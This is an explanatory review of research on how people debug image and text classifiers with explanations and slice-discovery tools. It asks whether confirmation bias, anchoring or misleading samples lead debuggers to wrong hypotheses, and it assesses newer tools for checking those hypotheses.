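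The paper's closing discussion contains the closest thing to a second report of confirmation bias. Balayn and colleagues write that some participants misread explanations after a brief look, "simply because they seemed to confirm their hypothesis". They don't say how many participants did this, or how long the same people looked at explanations that contradicted their hypothesis. Without that comparison, the brief looks could just be haste.

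Participants generally trusted the explanations. Only two asked how the researchers had computed the saliency maps, none considered that some of the marked pixels might be noise, and four questioned whether the global explanations were faithful to the model. They might have accepted an unwelcome explanation just as quickly.

More doubt didn't always help, either. Only one participant realised that an explanation comparing two species can make a feature look important when it hardly matters to the model overall. That participant then worried constantly that fixing one mix-up would create another, and so benefited little from the interface.

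### Did the explanations make people check more?

The same study also contains contrary evidence. Before building the interface, the researchers interviewed 18 practitioners about how they would debug a room-photo classifier, and most skipped testing their hypotheses. Participants using the bird interface tested more. Those who formed a hypothesis from a few saliency maps looked at more maps or checked whether the feature they suspected also appeared in the global explanations. Those who started from the global explanations looked for the feature in individual photos, including ones the model had misclassified.

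Some of this checking was good. Participants saw in the global explanations that the model recognised pine grosbeaks by the colour red. They then looked at the only American goldfinch the model had labelled as a grosbeak, and found that the brightness of the photo had given the bird a reddish patch. A model that recognised grosbeaks by their shape would have been less likely to make that mistake, so this photo is better evidence for the colour hypothesis than a dozen more photos of red males would be.

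Balayn and colleagues credit the variety of explanations for the extra checking. They may be right, but their comparison can't establish it. The people in the interviews described what they would do with a hypothetical model, whereas those in the later study had a working tool that let them check something in a few clicks. A tool with only saliency maps might have had the same effect. More checking also isn't necessarily better checking, and the participant with the colour theory was one of those who checked.

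### How practitioners choose which failures to examine

People's first hypothesis depends on which failures they look at first. *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) describes how 18 practitioners said they would choose which failures to examine first. The classifier again labelled photos of rooms, but this time it was explicitly meant to help blind people understand the spaces they live in. The study's design is so similar to that of the earlier interviews that the paper may be a fuller report of them, so it would be unwise to count the two papers as independent evidence.

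Most of the practitioners said they would start with the most frequent errors. Two experienced ones would start with the rarest, because they thought hard cases were the most informative and that solving them might also solve the common ones. Another would look at both extremes. Starting with the frequent errors is a sensible way to raise accuracy quickly, but it means that most people's first ideas will come from the same few cells of the confusion matrix and may be a poor guide to the other errors.

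Experience affected where practitioners looked for the cause. The most experienced usually left the images until last. They would first try other model designs and training settings and keep whatever worked best, often without a specific hypothesis. Those with less experience went to the data because that was the part they understood. People in both groups had narrowed the search before seeing any evidence about this particular model. Often they did not yet have a hypothesis to favour, which confirmation bias requires.

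Three-quarters of the practitioners with medium or high experience discussed searching for implicit failures only when the interviewers prompted them. The brief contained a strong hint of such failures, since the training photos came from the web but blind users would be taking pictures in their own homes. One practitioner said they would no longer look at saliency maps if accuracy were 99.9 per cent, a rule that would leave a bug like the merganser's in place.

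Only three of the 18 practitioners would have tested a hypothesis in any way other than trying out a correction. One gave the example of a model that seems to recognise kitchens by the colour white. They would mask everything in the photo that wasn't white and see whether the model became more confident that it was a kitchen. A drop in confidence would count against the hypothesis.

Practitioners usually tested a hypothesis by making the correction and checking whether the model improved. Balayn and colleagues think this is probably less efficient, because it means retraining the model for each hypothesis. It is also a weak test. If a practitioner adds photos of kitchens that aren't white, the new photos will also contain different stools, windows and lighting. Accuracy might therefore rise even if the model's real problem was the stools, and she would probably conclude that she had been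 right about the colour.

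## Do explanations make people hold on to their first idea about a model?

Unlike the bird-classifier study, several larger studies compared people who saw different explanations, or the same explanations in a different order. People in these studies often accepted a faulty model even after seeing an explanation, and sometimes the explanation led them to accept it. There is much less evidence that explanations made people hold on to their first hypothesis, mainly because most of the researchers never recorded what that hypothesis was.

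An explanation could do harm by giving someone a wrong idea about a model, or by making them slower to drop an idea they already have. Only the second is confirmation bias. To detect it, an experimenter would have to record people's initial ideas, show them evidence against those ideas, and check whether people with explanations revise their views less than people without them.

### Making sense of a suspicious chart

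Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. The researchers had altered the data to imitate common problems. For example, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, as if someone had carelessly filled in missing ages. The model learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to be well paid, so a chart of its behaviour had a spike at 38.

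Each participant used one of two tools that explain models by charting how much each feature, such as age or education, contributes to the predictions. Participants then answered questions about the data and the model, six of which involved a problem. They noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. That average overstates how well they spotted problems, because most of the credit came from two questions that asked fairly directly about a limitation, such as whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work. The other four problems were defects in the data itself, and the 11 participants together noticed 11 of a possible 44. Four people questioned the spike at age 38, and only one noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three names.

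Some participants saw the spike and talked themselves into accepting it. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical test on age, found that the result matched the chart, and concluded, "All's good!" But the test used the same altered data, so its result would have matched the chart whether or not the spike was real.

This may be confirmation bias, but nobody knows what these participants believed before they saw the chart. Several said they trusted the tools because the tools were popular and publicly available. People who believe any chart from a well-known tool have misplaced trust, but they aren't defending a belief they already held.

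Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but just as confident that the explanations were reasonable and just as willing to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated the model as more or less ready for use.

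Participants could evidently find a plausible interpretation of either set of charts. One who saw the genuine charts thought the model was right to expect widowed people to earn more, because they are more likely to inherit assets. Another, who saw the rearranged charts, wrote that the charts helped in inferring "reasonable things about the model".

However, many participants couldn't read the charts. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately describe the score on the chart for a single prediction, and more than half didn't understand it at all. People who don't know what a chart measures are unlikely to notice when it contradicts their idea about the model. Participants with more machine-learning experience were less confident in the explanations (r = −0.17) and in the model (r = −0.27), but both correlations were weak.

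Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), found a similar gap between noticing something odd and acting on it. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Participants saw photos of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings depended on the model's defect and on the method used to make the maps:

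| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most people who saw the model that relied on the background said the maps hadn't highlighted what they expected, but some still recommended the model. People rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, and overwhelmingly gave its wrong predictions as the reason.

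Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rely mainly on predictions and fail to identify defective models from saliency maps. Ignoring the maps was sensible for the model with wrong labels, because in a separate test on a bird-and-dog classifier, the researchers found that maps for wrongly labelled photos looked much the same as maps from a model trained on the right labels. Participants' hesitation over the background model is more worrying, because those maps did show signs of the defect. Hesitating over a strange map isn't the same as clinging to a theory, though, and participants gave only one rating per model condition, so the study can't show whether anyone resisted changing their mind.

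### Finding one bias and missing another

If a first finding blocks later ones, people should recognise one of a model's biases and miss others. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked each participant about several attributes of the same model, so their data can be checked for this pattern.

The researchers invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. Peeky has one pair of legs moved in towards its body, and Stretchy has them moved outwards. The researchers also arranged the training images so that colour and the shape of the blocks were related to the species. The resulting model relied on leg position, colour and block shape, but not consistently on the background or the animal's posture. After watching training videos, participants said whether each of these five attributes was relevant to the model, so guessing would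 give a score of 50 per cent.

One group saw a simple baseline with no explanation beyond the model's own outputs: a grid of 50 images sorted by how certain the model was that each showed a Peeky or a Stretchy. Another group saw counterfactuals, versions of an image that change step by step until the model changes its answer. A third saw "concepts", sets of images with highlighted regions that correspond to patterns inside the model. Of the 240 people who completed the study, the researchers kept 192 after removing those who had misunderstood the task or copied and pasted their answers. The percentages of correct answers were:

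| Attribute | Truth | Baseline grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Relevant | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Overall | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals did not do significantly better than the grid overall, and concepts did far worse than guessing.

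In the baseline group, 93 per cent recognised that shape mattered but only 59 per cent recognised that colour did, so at least a third of the group must have found the shape bias and missed the colour bias. Finding the shape bias may have kept them from noticing the other, but the researchers had also deliberately made colour harder to spot, by relating it to the species mainly in animals whose leg position was ambiguous. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed a second model with the same colour bias and no shape bias. Participants also had to give an answer about colour whatever else they had found, whereas someone debugging a model can stop after finding one bias.

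In their written answers, some participants made an error that is almost the opposite of confirmation bias. They expected every image to fit a hypothesis and dropped it when one didn't. One ruled out colour because both species included blue animals. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, because a model can rely on colour even when not every blue animal is a Peeky. Advice to look for counter-evidence could make this mistake more common, unless people also understand that a model may use a feature only some of the time.

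The counterfactuals helped people judge the role of colour but gave some of them a false idea about the background. The software that made the altered images also shifted the background colour slightly, by 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.662 for the position of the legs. Of the 21 participants who mentioned the background shift, 12 concluded that the background mattered. In the concept explanations, the highlighting often covered the whole animal, so participants couldn't tell whether colour, shape or legs were responsible. These participants misread a confusing display, which can be explained without assuming that they were holding on to a first idea.

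### A visible formula and an overpriced apartment

Explanations can also make people less likely to notice an error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four online experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model, which multiplied features such as floor area by fixed amounts and added up the results. Some saw these amounts (a "clear" model), while others saw only the predicted price (a "black box"). The model used either two features or eight, and both versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment.

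The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers exploited this weakness by making up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high. A participant who noticed the strange layout should have given a price well below the model's.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw a clear model stayed closer to its inflated price than those who saw a black box. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to a typical American level, had the same result. Going by the test statistics, the gap was small to moderate, at about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in the second. For a less peculiar apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, neither experiment found a significant difference in how far people strayed from the model's price.

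Anchoring could explain this. In both experiments, participants first guessed what the model would predict, and the guess stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. People who could see the two-feature formula guessed the model's prediction well, so they had a high number on the screen for the apartment that the model overpriced. People with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower. If estimates drift towards a visible number, the people with the formula will end up too high.

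In the third experiment, 1,000 people instead priced all 12 apartments before they heard about any model. They then saw each apartment again, with their first price and the model's prediction, and gave a final price. This time, those with a clear model did no worse on the odd apartments than those with a black box. Anchoring would explain this too, since everyone now had their own price on the screen. But people who had already priced an apartment themselves may also have been more likely to notice its layout.

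To test whether people were anchoring on their own guesses of the model's prediction, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a fourth experiment with 800 people, none of whom had to guess. People who saw the clear model still stayed closer to the inflated price than those who saw the black-box model, by about a third of a standard deviation, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation. The difference was no longer significant among the half of participants who saw a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers attribute the effect to information overload, in which the details of the model distract people from the details of the apartment.

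"Overload" may be too strong, because the clear model in the fourth experiment had only two features. Seeing the formula could also persuade people by giving them a reason for the high price, namely three bathrooms at $350,000 each. The message is also hard to interpret, because it included a request to consider the layout when making predictions, and some people may simply have complied. Whichever explanation is right, these participants made mistakes without having committed to any hypothesis about the model.

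### How far people move from their own first guess

The third apartment experiment also measured directly how much people held on to a first estimate. The measure, called weight of advice, is

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

A weight of advice of 0 means a person kept her first estimate, and 1 means she adopted the model's. Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees the model's prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of 0.25.

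If seeing how a model works made people hold on to their first estimates, they would give less weight to a clear model's predictions than to a black box's. The researchers had predicted that people would give more, but they found no significant difference between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. This is one of the few direct tests of whether an explanation changes how far people revise a first judgement, although the judgement was about a price and not about what was wrong with a model.

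He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) also recorded first answers in *To Err Is AI!*. Their 234 participants read hotel reviews and decided whether each was genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. They then saw an AI system's verdict, with the most influential words highlighted, and could change their answer. Between two batches of ten reviews, most participants practised debugging. They corrected the highlights on eight further reviews, said whether the AI's verdict was right and then learned how they had done. The researchers hoped this would teach people when to trust the AI.

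Among those who practised, average accuracy fell from 67 to 63 per cent. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the right answer 38 per cent of the time before practising and 30 per cent of the time afterwards.

Participants in this study usually kept their wrong first answers when shown an explanation. But everyone saw explanations, so the study can't show that explanations were responsible. Participants also thought the AI was right on about six reviews in ten, when it was right on eight. Their low estimate of its accuracy is another possible reason they kept their own answers.

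It is also unclear whether the practice made things worse. A control group read the same eight reviews without debugging or feedback, and changes in reliance on the AI did not differ significantly between this group and the others. Tiredness could explain some of the decline, since the session took 51 minutes on average. The practice reviews were also unrepresentative, because the AI was wrong on half of them, so participants who trusted it less afterwards may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from what they saw.

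Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *The Impact of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Users' Information Processing*, make the most explicit claim that explanations and confirmation bias work together. They report that explanations lead people to adjust their mental models, their working ideas of how things behave, but that confirmation bias affects these adjustments, so misconceptions can persist and even accumulate. In one of their studies, they asked real-estate experts to estimate listing prices for German apartments. The result suggests that people learn selectively from explanations. But these experts were pricing apartments rather than looking for faults in a model, and someone debugging a model who has just seen a prediction fail may be more willing to reconsider.

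### First impressions of the whole model

People may also hold on to a general impression, such as "this model is pretty good". Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, studied this with a tool that searches cooking videos for particular actions and objects. Participants used it to check whether kitchen staff were following a list of rules. Some participants started with rules involving things the tool recognised well, and others started with rules involving things it recognised badly. The researchers also varied whether participants saw explanations of the tool's answers.

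People who saw the tool's strengths first made significantly more errors because they relied too much on its answers. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors and relied more on themselves, but they underestimated what the tool could do. This is good evidence that early experience affects later judgement. A bad first impression helps someone whose task is to catch mistakes, but it hinders someone who has to describe accurately what a model does well.

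Participants could choose their own searches, so the order of the rules may have influenced what they looked at as well as how they interpreted it. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) removed that choice in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*. They were interested in systems that show people a series of predictions with explanations and use their corrections to improve the model. In two experiments, 713 people looked at blurred photographs, each containing a face. A box marked the region that had supposedly led a model to detect the face, and participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. There was no model, so the researchers could decide exactly when the box was wrong.

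In the first experiment, 359 people judged the same 40 images, and 60 per cent of the boxes each person saw were correct. One group saw most of the wrong boxes in the first half, another saw most of them in the second half, and a third saw them evenly spread. The order hardly affected the quality of people's corrections. On average, their final box covered 75 or 76 per cent of the correct area in all three groups.

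The order in which people saw the model's errors had a clear effect only when the model's box was wrong and the image was difficult. In those cases, the final boxes of people who saw most of the errors early overlapped the model's by 19 per cent, compared with 24 per cent in each of the other groups. Seeing more errors early apparently made people slightly less willing to accept doubtful boxes. They didn't seem to notice this, since all three groups rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically.

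The second experiment tested the effect of order across two sessions. In the first, its 354 participants saw a model that was right 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the time. They were then told that the model had been updated, and in the second session everyone saw the same images and boxes. The first session had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the model, and average accuracy was 78 per cent in every group. On wrong boxes, accuracy ranged from 68 to 70 per cent. This difference was statistically significant, but Pesenti and colleagues think it may be noise. They suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. They also describe an earlier study by Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) that found no order effect on trust across sessions, though it measured what people said about their trust, not what they did.

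Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects aren't a significant problem for systems of this kind. That seems fair for quick corrections to individual explanations, but each photo contained the correct answer, and participants didn't have to work out why the model was wrong. A debugger explaining a saliency map has much more room for interpretation. The one clear effect appeared in the difficult images, where a first impression can most influence what people see.

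In the 2024 hotel-review study, He and colleagues also varied the order of the debugging examples, showing them best first, worst first or at random. The order made no significant difference to people's reliance on the AI. The researchers nevertheless suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early may have discouraged people from relying on it. As partial support, they note that 14 of the 60 people who started with the good examples later scored above 80 per cent, against 9 of the 58 who started with the bad ones. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, and 11 of the 57 people in the control group also scored above 80 per cent.

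### Which mistakes count as confirmation bias?

Bias towards a first impression is best supported where the researchers controlled the order of events, but there the impression was of how good the model was. Where people had to find particular faults, the simpler explanations are usually enough:

| Study | What people did | Bias towards a first idea? |
|---|---|---|
| Nourani and colleagues | Relied too much on a tool after a good start | Yes, about the tool's overall quality |
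| Pesenti and colleagues | Accepted slightly fewer doubtful boxes after a bad start | Yes, but small |
| Bauer and colleagues | Kept misconceptions after seeing explanations | Yes, in a pricing task |
| Kaur and colleagues | Found reasons to accept suspicious charts | Possibly, but misplaced trust and misreading explain much of it |
| He and colleagues | Kept wrong first answers | Possibly, but they also underestimated the AI |
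| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Stayed close to an inflated price | Mostly distraction, perhaps with some anchoring |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Hesitated to reject a model with strange saliency maps | No sign of it |
| Sixt and colleagues | Missed a subtle bias and misread highlighted regions | No sign of it, and some gave up a true idea too soon |

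## How often is a convincing hypothesis about a failing group wrong?

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed people groups of photos on which a model had done badly and asked them to describe the kind of photo it failed on. The researchers then tested the model on more photos of each kind described. Only about half of the descriptions they could check were right.

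### Letting an algorithm pick the photos

A debugger who wants to know which slices of the data a model fails on often has no labels to sort by. Her bird photos are labeled by species, but not by whether they show snow or a branch in front of the bird. Slice discovery doesn't need the missing labels. An algorithm clusters the photos into groups whose members look alike and include many errors. A person then looks at each group and gives it a name, such as "birds in snow", which is a hypothesis about where the model fails.

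The algorithm compares photos using embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each image and that are similar for similar images. Johnson and colleagues tested two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot. Domino takes its embeddings from CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, and picks the clusters where predictions differ most from the true labels. PlaneSpot uses embeddings from inside the model being debugged, along with that model's confidence. It ranks clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, so it favours large groups.

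*Domino* (2022) assumes in its formal problem statement that the data contain slices that an expert would recognise and on which the model does worse. An algorithm succeeds if, for each of these slices, it finds a group made up mostly of that slice's members. Researchers can check this on a dataset whose failing slices they already know, but someone debugging a new model doesn't know them and has to judge a group by looking at it.

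Many researchers had judged their own algorithms in much the same way, by looking at the first few images in each group and trying to describe what they had in common. If a description fitted most of the group, some researchers took this as a sign that the algorithm worked. In an earlier study by Singla and colleagues (2021), data scientists formed hypotheses from an algorithm's groups, but the researchers didn't check whether those hypotheses were correct.

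### The performance gap

Johnson and colleagues measured correctness with the performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the whole class − accuracy on the group

A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's detection rate for the group was more than 20 percentage points below its overall rate. For example, if a model detects 70 per cent of all stop signs but only 45 per cent of those in snow, the gap is 25 points, so the hypothesis that it does worse on stop signs in snow would count as correct.

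This standard is fairly demanding, because a hypothesis about a group with a gap of 0.15 counts as wrong even though the model does worse on that group. The gap also tests only where the model fails, so someone who correctly says that it misses stop signs in snow may still be wrong about the reason.

### What people saw and how often they were right

The model in the study named the objects in everyday photos. The researchers planted no bugs in it because they wanted to study natural errors. They chose five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and, for each, used only photos that contained it, so every error was a missed object.

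Each algorithm produced four groups of photos for each kind of object. As a baseline, the researchers made the same number of groups from randomly chosen errors, to imitate someone scrolling through an unsorted list of mistakes. Fifteen computer-science students with some training in machine learning each described 12 of the 60 groups, without knowing which method had produced them. Three students described each group, which gave 180 hypotheses.

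Participants saw 40 random photos of the object and the model's overall accuracy on it. They then saw 20 photos from a group, with the model's errors outlined in red and its accuracy on those 20 shown above. They wrote a description of the group, clicked on the photos that fitted it, and rated how hard the group was to describe.

To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to find the photos that best matched its description. They went through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that actually fit. They found fewer than 15 such photos for 44 hypotheses, so they checked only the other 136.

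Of the 136 hypotheses that were checked, 70 (51 per cent) were correct. The figure for all 180 could be from 39 per cent, if all the unchecked ones were wrong, to 63 per cent, if they were all right.

People's hypotheses were right 35 per cent of the time when they saw random errors, 49 per cent with PlaneSpot's groups and 73 per cent with Domino's. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant, and it remained so when the researchers moved the threshold for a correct hypothesis anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4. But their test treated the hypotheses as independent, although each person wrote several and three people described the same photos. The evidence for Domino is therefore probably somewhat weaker than the test suggests.

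The percentages also depend a lot on the method used to find photos for the check. CLIP tends to select clear, typical pictures, which are easier for the model. The model detected broccoli in 88 per cent of the 100 photos that best matched "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58 per cent of all the broccoli photos. The main check therefore compared the photos for each hypothesis with 100 photos of the class that CLIP had also selected.

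The researchers tried two alternatives. One compared the photos for each hypothesis with the entire class. The other did the same but searched differently, looking for photos that matched the hypothesis better than they matched the name of the class. For "a giraffe with zebras", an ordinary search may return very clear giraffes and no zebras, and the second kind of search avoids this. The percentages of correct hypotheses were:

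| Photos shown | Main check | Whole class, ordinary search | Whole class, contrasting search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35 | 20 | 48 |
| PlaneSpot | 49 | 41 | 67 |
| Domino | 73 | 53 | 89 |
| All | 51 | 37 | 68 |

The 37 per cent figure is probably too low, because it comes from comparing easy photos of the group with a class that includes difficult ones. The 68 per cent figure may well be too high, because the contrasting search found photos that were unusually hard for the model. So roughly a third to two-thirds of the hypotheses were wrong. Domino did best on all three checks.

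### A good fit did not make a hypothesis more likely to be right

Participants found the algorithms' groups easier to describe than the random errors, and their descriptions fitted about 13 out of 20 photos in the algorithms' groups, compared with 9 for the random errors. PlaneSpot did as well as Domino on both measures, even though it had no clear advantage over random errors in how often participants' hypotheses were right.

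For the two algorithms, the number of photos that fitted a hypothesis hardly predicted whether it was correct. That number had a correlation of 0.08 with the size of the performance gap and 0.06 with whether the hypothesis passed the threshold, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60 per cent were correct, compared with 61 per cent of all hypotheses. With fewer than 90 hypotheses, these results rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

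People also often disagreed about what a group showed. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25 per cent of the 40 groups the algorithms produced. In one of these, all three thought the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. For 30 per cent of the groups, all three descriptions were different. The researchers measured agreement generously, counting two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so.

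Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean anyone was wrong. If one person writes "giraffes at dusk" and another writes "giraffes behind fences", the model may do badly on both. But the photos in a group don't have one obvious name that any careful viewer will find.

A hypothesis counts as "convincing" here if the description fitted the photos, whether or not the participant believed it. The researchers told participants to give one description for every group, even if the photos seemed to have little in common, so some of the wrong hypotheses may have been reluctant guesses. They also asked participants to estimate the model's accuracy on the kind of photo they had described, and to say how confident they were in that estimate. The researchers didn't report these answers, which could have shown whether participants knew when their descriptions might be wrong.

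### Twenty photos of snow

A hypothesis can fit every photo on the screen and still be wrong. Suppose a model gets 70 per cent of a class right, and the class includes 100 photos taken in snow. The model gets 70 of those right too, so snow makes no difference. A slice discovery tool now picks out 20 of the snow photos, 16 of which are errors (the figures are invented):

| Snow photos | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
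|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 on display | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| The other 80 | 66 | 14 | 82.5% |
| All 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |

The debugger sees 20 photos that all contain snow. The accuracy shown above them is 20 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the class. She concludes from this 50-point gap that the model fails in snow, but the real gap between snow photos and the whole class is zero.

Looking harder at the 20 photos can't help her. She could enlarge each one, confirm that it contains snow and ask a colleague to check, and their observations would all be accurate. But if the model did get only 20 per cent of snow photos right, a typical set of 20 would also contain 16 errors. Because the display looks the same in both cases, it provides almost no evidence about snow by the ratio that Nickerson uses. The photos she needs to see to correct her mistake are among the 80 that the tool left out.

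Testing photos that fit a hypothesis normally shows whether it is too broad, but here the tool has already removed most of the photos that fit and that the model gets right. Johnson and colleagues weren't surprised by this kind of problem, since slice discovery algorithms are built to return groups with many errors, and an algorithm can do that by picking the model's mistakes out of an ordinary group. They warned participants that the photos in a group might have nothing in common, but not that a group that looked coherent might be misleading.

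She can avoid this by taking a fresh sample of snow photos, chosen without regard to whether the model got them right. If she collects 40 and the model gets 28 right, its accuracy is 70 per cent and the gap is zero. If the true accuracy in snow were 50 per cent, she would see a result this good less than one time in a hundred. A smaller sample is more likely to mislead her. With 15 photos, the fewest that Johnson and colleagues accepted, a group with no real gap would appear to have one of more than 0.2 about one time in 20, even if she knew the accuracy of the class exactly.

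She also shouldn't sample only from the 80 photos the tool left out. The model gets 82.5 per cent of those right, so she might conclude that it does *better* in snow.

### Were the participants biased?

Even an unbiased person would make the mistake in the snow example, because the evidence is lopsided. Wrong hypotheses therefore don't measure confirmation bias, and Johnson and colleagues didn't claim to have measured it.

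Their design left little room for some forms of confirmation bias. Participants couldn't open more photos, so they couldn't seek out supporting ones or stop a search early. They could still have misread the photos. Someone who thought of snow after three photos might have counted a pale sky in the fourth as snow. To detect this, the researchers would have needed to know when each participant formed a hypothesis, or to compare the participant's clicks with those of someone who had none.

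The study does show why confirmation bias would be harmful at this stage. If about half of all first hypotheses are wrong, a debugger who then looks only for supporting evidence will often be defending a mistake. One participant seemed to see the need for a check, and wrote that it would have helped to retrieve other images to see how good the description was.

Johnson and colleagues propose that tools should retrieve counter-evidence. They point out that most tools for checking a hypothesis retrieve the examples most similar to those that already support it. In the snow example, counter-evidence would be the 70 snow photos that the model got right. They suggest that showing people such photos might combat confirmation bias and help them revise their hypotheses faster, but they didn't test this.

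Counter-evidence could also mislead people if a tool showed nothing else. Suppose the model did fail in snow and got only 40 of the 100 photos right. A tool could still fill the screen with 20 correct predictions and make snow look harmless. Some of Sixt and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake about colour. To find out whether the model fails more often in snow, a debugger needs its accuracy on a fair sample.

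### Newer tools for checking a hypothesis

Several tools since 2023 let people test a hypothesis while they debug. Not all of them give a fair sample.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that avoids the snow problem by checking the whole dataset. Suppose a debugger suspects that a model for detecting toxic comments does badly on comments about Muslims. A language model labels every comment as related to Muslims or not. The debugger then gets all the matching comments, including those that the toxicity model judged correctly. Labelling 6,000 comments this way cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human labellers.

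The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose membership they already knew. The model being debugged did significantly worse than average on seven of these, and SemSlicer identified all seven. It also wrongly flagged one other slice, comments about gay people. This is encouraging, because SemSlicer was right about 25 of the 26 slices even though the yes-or-no answers were often wrong.

This result isn't directly comparable with the 51 per cent in Johnson and colleagues' study, though. The hypotheses came from the datasets, not from people looking at errors, and a slice counted as failing if the difference was statistically significant, however small. Only one of the seven slices had a gap of more than 0.2. For comments about women, the model's accuracy was 87.3 per cent, compared with 93.5 per cent overall. The hypothesis that the model did worse on these comments would be right if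 any significant difference counted, but wrong if the gap had to be more than 0.2.

Yang and colleagues also worked with one researcher who was studying how well language models agreed with different groups of people. The researcher's first slice, "gender", turned out to be full of texts that merely contained words like "he" and "she", so the researcher switched to "power imbalance", which was closer to the intended meaning. Seeing a fuller set of examples evidently helped the researcher define the slice, but nobody measured whether it made the researcher's conclusions more accurate.

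In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) had six experts from the car industry try a tool of the same name for models that find and outline objects in photos. One expert's test shows how a check can go wrong. The expert suspected that snow made a model miss cars, so they searched for cars in snowy weather and moved a slider until the results contained 13 errors, 8 of them missed cars. By the tool's figures, the model had found only 27 per cent of the cars in this group, compared with about 78 per cent of all cars. The expert concluded that snow-covered cars, branches and poor visibility could cause problems.

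This is like the invented snow example. The search looks only through the model's errors. The tool then adds correct detections if they look similar enough to one of those errors, and the reported figures imply that it added just three. If the model had correctly found 50 cars in snow that looked different from the ones it missed, the test would not have counted them. Snow may well have been a problem, but the test would probably have given the same result either way. The expert also chose the cut-off after seeing the results, which would make it easy to keep the examples that fitted the idea.

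Tools for tabular data have less trouble with this, because a rule such as "departure delay over an hour" picks out every matching passenger, whether or not the model was right about them. They have a different problem when an algorithm searches through thousands of rules. Suppose a model is wrong about 5 per cent of passengers, and a tool tests 1,000 groups of 50 whose true error rate is also 5 per cent. About 12 of the groups will have an error rate of 14 per cent or more by chance, and the tool will rank those groups first.

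*Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) reduces this risk by finding groups in one part of the data and reporting figures from the other, where a group that stood out by chance will usually look normal. *Tempo* (2025) uses the same safeguard. It protects against chance findings, but it doesn't show whether a group's stated property is the cause of the errors or just tends to occur alongside the cause.

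When 13 data scientists tried Divisi on a survey of airline passengers, six wrote their own rules to test hypotheses, and five wondered whether a pattern might be random or spurious. One had expected flight delays to be the main source of complaints and was surprised not to see them near the top of the list. This person then made a rule for long delays and confirmed that other groups were more dissatisfied. The participant was checking a prior belief against evidence that could contradict it, although the belief concerned passengers and not a model's errors. Sivaraman and colleagues didn't measure how many of the participants' conclusions were correct.

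A stricter automatic check tests whether errors become more common as examples fit a hypothesis better. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *GH-ESD* (2025), a model scores how well each object in a photo fits a description such as "bicycle at night". The software keeps the hypothesis only if the error rate rises with the score. The test also includes correctly detected objects, so a hypothesis can fail, as the one about snow should. On a set of object-detection failures that experts had grouped by hand, 73 per cent of the method's top ten results were right, compared with 63 per cent for the best competing method.

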